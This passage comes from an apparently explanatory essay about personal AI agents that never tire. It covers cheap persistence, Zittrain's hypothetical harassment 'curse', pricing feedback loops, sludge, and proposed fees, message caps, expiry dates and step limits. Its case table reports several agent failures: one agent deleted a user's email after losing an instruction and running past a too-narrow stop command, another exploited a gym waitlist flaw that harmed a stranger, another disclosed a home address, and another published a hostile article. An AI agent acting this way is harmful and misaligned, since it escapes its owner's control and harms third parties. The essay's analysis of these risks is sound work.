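An agent can also keep working after its task has stopped being useful. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called for controls on agents in a 2024 essay for The Atlantic. In a podcast about the essay, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he described agents that an owner can "set and forget". Regular payments for a service give the customer a chance to reconsider each time, and they leave a trail back to the customer. Someone who pays for years of computing in advance gets no such reminder. A heartbeat that costs a few cents a day creates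 the same problem on a smaller scale. A human assistant who was still trying to book an anniversary dinner a month after the date would mention it, or at least send a bill that the owner would notice.

Zittrain describes a "curse", in which someone spends $500 on an agent that makes another person miserable wherever the victim appears online. The agent continues after the buyer has forgotten the grudge. At 10 cents a message, $500 pays for 5,000 messages. It would be hard to hire a person to do this for $500, and that person might tire of it or feel ashamed.

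Finally, thousands of agents can share one model and make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 customers are waiting for parcels from one shop, and each has an assistant. If the assistants were human, and one in 100 wrongly reported a parcel missing because it hadn't arrived by morning, the shop would get 100 mistaken complaints. If they were all agents using a model that always made this mistake, the shop would get 10,000 on the same day. But it could prevent them all by adding a delivery time to its emails.

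Programs that work as intended can also cause trouble together. Zittrain recalls two Amazon booksellers who apparently used simple pricing rules. One kept its price about 1% below the other's, and the other stayed about 30% above the first. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price by almost 29% each round, until a book worth perhaps $20 cost about $2.4 million. At one round a day, that takes about a month and a half. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes such chain reactions as a greater risk than one agent booking the wrong flight. So far, though, most documented cases with personal agents involve a single agent.

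### Which cases fit the argument

The friction argument predicts that agents will do things that would be too expensive to have a person do. It explains some of the cases well but others hardly at all.

| Case | Would the cost of a person's time have prevented it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stuyvenberg's car purchase | Perhaps, with eight to ten dealers to answer | Cheap persistence |
| Roszak's returns | Yes | Cheap persistence |
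| Spam from the Bottleneck Labs businesses | Probably | Cheap persistence and an open-ended goal |
| Gym waitlist | Perhaps, since finding the flaw took skill | No limit on the means |
| MJ Rathbun's article | Perhaps | The agent's instructions, its model and poor supervision |
| Robb's home address | No | No limit on the means |
| Email to Lemonade | No | A misread message |
| Yue's deleted email | No | A lost instruction and a stop command that was too narrow |
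| Boyd's 500 messages | No | Probably a reply loop |
| Instinct's use of Vo's old email | No | Stored copies |

The last three are plain software failures. Yue's agent wasn't pursuing her interests too aggressively when it deleted her email, and a higher price per action wouldn't have preserved her instruction. Low cost can still make a software failure worse. If each of Boyd's messages had cost a dollar, he would probably have had a spending limit that stopped the loop early.

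The benefits, such as Roszak's returns, fit the argument better than the harms do. The gym agent harmed a stranger with a single cancellation, and Muse revealed an address in a single message. A person could have done either in a minute. Both harms came from poor judgement, and making agents more expensive would do little to prevent them.

The complaint bodies' experience with chatbot letters suggests that writing that is easy to produce burdens the people who receive it. The idea that agents will make people complain more often and for longer is still mainly a prediction.

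### Friction that companies create on purpose

Friction can be a useful brake, but it also traps many customers. The economist Richard Thaler called this kind of friction "sludge", and Sunstein explains that companies can use it to increase profits, for example by making a magazine subscription easy to start and tiresome to cancel. During the Covid pandemic, some gyms reportedly required members to cancel in person when they weren't allowed to go to the gym. Thaler said on the Freakonomics podcast that nobody designs such a rule innocently. Behavioral Scientist's *Intentional and Unintentional Sludge* notes that a gym gains from every member who forgets to cancel or gives up trying, because it collects the fee without providing the service.

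The Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, estimated that wasted time and direct losses cost Americans $165 billion a year, or nearly $500 a person, as Fortune (2026) reported. The total depends on how one values an hour on hold. In Britain, the charity network Citizens Advice looked at cases in 2017 and found that customers had paid an average of £160 over three months for subscriptions they didn't want. Companies had initially refused nine out of ten who tried to cancel. Customers who have been refused are more likely to seek help, so the refusal rate among all customers who try to cancel is probably lower.

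Friction also affects people unequally. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) warns that such friction, which it calls sludge, can hurt the most vulnerable people. People with a lawyer or a personal assistant have always been able to press a claim, and a cheap agent could give a night-shift worker some of that persistence. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) argues that people should have personal agents they trust to question and contest important decisions made by institutions' AI systems. Consumer Reports and Stanford University are exploring an agent that would be "loyal by design" to the consumer, according to Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*.

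On this view, a shop that spends $5 on each refund email is mostly to blame, because it could automatically issue the refunds its own rules require. This is a good answer when the recipient designed the friction and profits from it, but a poor one when the recipient is a volunteer like Shambaugh, who gained nothing from MJ Rathbun's persistence and had only his own time to deal with it.

Removing friction also shifts money between customers. Suppose a seller offers a $10 rebate and 31% of buyers claim it, so it costs the seller $3.10 per sale on average. If agents claim it for everyone, the cost rises to $10. The seller may then cut the rebate to about $3.10 to keep its costs the same. Buyers who used to forget would gain $3.10, and those who always sent the form would lose $6.90. That seems fairer than a discount that depends on remembering a form.

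Some friction serves a legitimate purpose, such as keeping out ineligible people, slowing impulsive decisions, protecting privacy, collecting useful information, or directing scarce help to those who need it most. Sunstein lists these justifications but thinks they are usually more attractive in principle than in practice. Agents weaken some of them further. For example, waiting in a long queue might once have shown how badly someone wanted something, but it no longer does if everyone has an agent that can wait indefinitely.

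An agent that fills in forms helps only the people who have one, so an office that already knows who qualifies for a benefit can do better by enrolling them automatically. Sunstein describes a US programme that enrols eligible children in free school meals without an application. It reached more than 11 million children in 2014–15, about 91% of those eligible.

### Agents answering agents

The most obvious response for a company is to have its own agent answer the customer's agent. Grok Bot, a paid service, now works through phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills with companies that may also be using AI to handle the call, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). If the shop's own agent cut the cost of answering an email from $5 to 10 cents, the persistent agent in the example would cost the shop an average of 47 cents instead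 of $23.50.

This solves the cost problem but doesn't settle the dispute. A company could tell its agent to refuse every claim, and the two agents could exchange emails for months at almost no cost to either side. Long calls also use up a Grok Bot subscriber's weekly allowance, so a company that wanted fewer calls could keep the caller on hold. The subscriber is still legally responsible for the calls, including for following the laws on recording and robocalls.

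Customers without an agent are likely to lose most, because they would have to argue with the company's agent themselves. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half had tried to get around a company's chatbot and only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request. Parloa, which paid for the poll, sells customer service agents, so it had little reason to make them look unpopular. But the poll also found that 85% would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

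From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back (PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026)). If personal agents can use this right for their owners, they may ask for a person on every call. That would bring back the staff costs that companies hoped to avoid, and people with urgent problems might have to wait longer.

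Agents can be useful on both sides when the facts are clear. A shop's agent could check the order, confirm that the return was on time and refund the customer within a minute. In a real disagreement, a person should make the final decision, and both sides should agree beforehand to end the dispute there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools to enforce commitments between agents, which might help hold both sides to that agreement. Wilson (2026), in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, argues that businesses must now prepare to serve customers' agents as well as customers. A large retailer can afford this preparation more easily than a gym or a dental practice.

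### Fees, limits and expiry dates

In the $40 example, if each email cost the owner a $1 fee on top of the agent's 10 cents, only the first would be worth sending. A $5 fee, equal to the shop's handling cost, would stop that one too, even when the shop owes the money. Shahidi and colleagues expect some social media sites to charge for each post, and point to a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge automated visitors for each page they collect. The argument for such fees is that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. But a shop that keeps the fees can profit from refusing valid claims.

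A better version would make the first two emails free, charge $1 for each later one, and return the fee if the customer wins. An owner with a 50% chance of winning $40 would readily send another email, but an owner with a 1% chance would stop, because the email would be worth 40 cents on average and would probably cost $1.10. This version would disadvantage customers who have no bank card and those who are right but don't expect anyone to believe them.

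Limiting the number of messages avoids charging anyone, but the limit has to apply to the whole case. An agent allowed one email a week would still send all five, only more slowly. A limit of two emails per case would cut the shop's average cost from $23.50 to $9.75. It would be most likely to hurt people who explain themselves badly at first or find new evidence later, so a human should be able to make exceptions. A limit on the total number of emails the shop accepts each day would be worse, because the fastest agents could use it up before anyone else had written.

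Spending caps protect the owner much more than the recipient. A $20 monthly cap still allows 200 emails at 10 cents each, which would cost the shop $1,000 to answer. A cap on purchases would have prevented the $30,000 ticket, but it wouldn't have helped the stranger at the gym. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. These are more useful for harms like the stranger's, though not every harm can be undone.

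Zittrain suggests borrowing a rule from the internet to stop agents from continuing work that is no longer needed. Each packet of data has a limit on how many times machines can pass it on, so that a misdirected packet doesn't circulate forever. An agent could likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarted it. A label showing how many steps remain would also warn recipients, since an agent with a million left might deserve a closer look.

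An expiry date would be easier for owners to understand. A search for a restaurant table could end on the evening of the dinner, and a refund claim could end after 30 days unless the owner renewed it. An agent that wakes every half hour would still wake 1,440 times in 30 days, so it would need a message limit as well. Expiry dates wouldn't have stopped the gym agent, which acted within minutes, or MJ Rathbun, which published its article within two hours. Owners who rely on an agent because they are ill or forgetful might also miss a renewal and lose a benefit, though a reminder to a relative would reduce that risk.

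Rules like these are easiest to enforce on large services such as Muse. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could remove the expiry date. To encourage people to label their agents, Zittrain suggests limiting the liability of those who do and having recipients treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion. Anyone harmed by a labelled agent would then have to bear any losses above the limit.
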